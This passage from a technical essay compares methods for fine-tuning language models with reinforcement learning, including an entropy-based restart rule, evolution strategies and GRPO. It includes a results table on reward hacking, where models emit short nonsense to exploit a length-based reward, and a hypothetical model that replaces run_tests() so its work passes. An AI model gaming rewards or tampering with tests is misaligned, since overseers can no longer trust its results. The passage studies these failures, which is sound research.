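Because of the second condition, the rule does not trigger when a model's entropy falls while its score improves. Ursem's diversity thresholds for genetic algorithms made no such exception.

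Tai and colleagues resumed the main run from step 20 with a different entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Entropy eventually recovered, and validation performance on a web-research benchmark rose above that of the original continuation, reaching 42.3% at step 25. This suggests that the model had stopped improving too early, but it is one run, and both settings changed together. A control with only the lower learning rate would show whether restoring entropy mattered.

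The rule would probably miss reward hacking, which it isn't designed to catch. The proxy reward rises while an exploit spreads, so the second condition fails. By the time the reward levels off, the exploit may already dominate and entropy may have stopped falling. Even if the rule triggered, it would restart training with the same flawed reward, and the entropy bonus might help the model find the exploit again.

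### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies come closer to a real genetic algorithm because they use a population of models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters using a population of only 30. Each iteration goes like this:

1. Make 30 copies of the model, each with different random noise added to its parameters.
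2. Let each copy answer the training prompts, always choosing the most likely token, and score the answers.
3. Standardise the 30 rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Move the original model's parameters towards the noise that earned high rewards and away from the noise that earned low ones.

The update is θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ, where εₙ is the noise in copy n, Zₙ is its standardised reward, N is the population size and α is the learning rate. The algorithm then discards the copies, so this population has no lasting lineages either.

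To compare side effects, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions concisely. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of a short correct answer, so a string of meaningless symbols could score as well as the right word.

| Method | KL penalty weight | Reward | KL divergence from the original | Hacking seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
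| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategies, less noise | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategies, more noise | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short nonsense when it had a weak KL penalty or none. Stronger penalties prevented this. Evolution strategies did not produce such nonsense, even without a KL penalty, and they reached at least as high a reward. This is direct evidence on hacking, but it comes from one simple task and one model, with four runs per setting.

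Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking because they optimise the average reward of many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. Suppose honest behaviour earns a reward of 0.8 in every copy, while an exploit earns 1 in 20% of the copies and nothing in the rest. The exploit averages only 0.2, so training favours honest behaviour. Qiu and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis that still lacks direct evidence. Ackermann and colleagues' results make it more plausible, since they also link less hacking to flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect reward.

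The explanation concerns how well a behaviour survives changes to the model's parameters, not how varied its outputs are. Qiu and colleagues did not report output diversity, and each copy gave only its most likely answer to a training prompt. The protection would also fail against an exploit that survives small parameter changes. A model that has learned to replace run_tests() might keep doing so after such changes, and averaging over the copies would then favour the exploit as strongly as GRPO does. Running evolution strategies in Deng and colleagues' coding environment would test this.
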